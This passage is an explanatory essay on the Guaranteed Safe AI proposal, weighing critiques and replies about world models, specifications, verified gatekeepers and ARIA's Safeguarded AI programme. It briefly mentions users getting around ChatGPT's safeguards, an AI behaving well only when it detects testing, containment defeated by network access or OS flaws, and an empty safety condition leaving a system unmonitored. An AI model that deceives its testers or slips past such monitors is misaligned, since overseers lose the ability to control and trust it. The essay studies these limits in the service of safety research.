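Dalrymple and colleagues want to provide this kind of assurance for advanced AI systems in general. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a sound bound on the risk. The first two correspond to a shield's environment abstraction and safety specification. The AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

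They begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case no number of test runs would be a fair sample of its later behaviour. A worst-case proof avoids this problem because it covers every policy, including deceptive ones.

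Critics doubt that the necessary world models can exist. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but this did not guarantee the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would then lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

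Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none lets the virus in. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a shield with a cautious model blocks harmless actions.

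This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it replaces "harmless" with "can't enter human cells". Dickson notes that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. The check would need further rules for that route and any others. The disagreement is therefore partly about the specification. A reader commented on Dickson's essay that the 2024 proposal includes narrower goals, such as machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

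Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a planner's model only has to be right about one course of action that works, while a safety proof needs a model that includes every route to harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

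The decomposition of risk supports Hatfield-Dodds on one point, because a proof does not change q. But moving the problem can be worthwhile if the new version has to be solved less often. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse specifications and verification methods across many AI systems, which would spread the work across them. Such reuse is most plausible in stable settings such as an electricity grid, and less plausible where each new system changes the world that the model describes.

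Some critics go further and argue that general verification is impossible in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier faces fundamental limits, however much computing power it has. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* answers an earlier argument of this kind with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. No method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but people can still prove that particular programs are. Shield designers benefit from this because they don't have to prove anything about the agent's own code.

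### Results since the proposal

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the AI's goals. The guarantee holds for actions that pass through a verified boundary, so direct network access or a flaw in the operating system can defeat it. It also doesn't cover properties that depend on the meaning of the AI's output, such as honesty and freedom from manipulation. Ammann accepts a similar limit and doesn't consider Guaranteed Safe AI promising for chatbots. *Containment Verification* also describes a case in which an empty safety condition passed the verifier and three further checks, leaving the running system unmonitored.

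*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents based on language models, identifies runtime monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. The survey also reports that blocking most unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely. No approach in the survey is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

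Progress on world models is harder to judge. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning models whose abstraction error can be measured, which would help engineers estimate q. However, Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that even when a world model predicts accurately, errors in memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes some of the most rigorous kinds as still challenging to build.

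The largest practical test was to come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, which set up a £59 million programme. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative guarantees in physical settings and build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has since cancelled the next round of physical applications and moved its focus to general tools and cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

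ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change isn't evidence that adequate world models are impossible. But it postpones the demonstrations that might have persuaded critics. The two sides also disagree least about software, because a program's code is already a formal object.

Faster AI has made proofs easier to produce, but Dickson expected modelling and specification to remain the harder part. Ammann takes a similar view in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, arguing that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and generate counterexamples for human reviewers.
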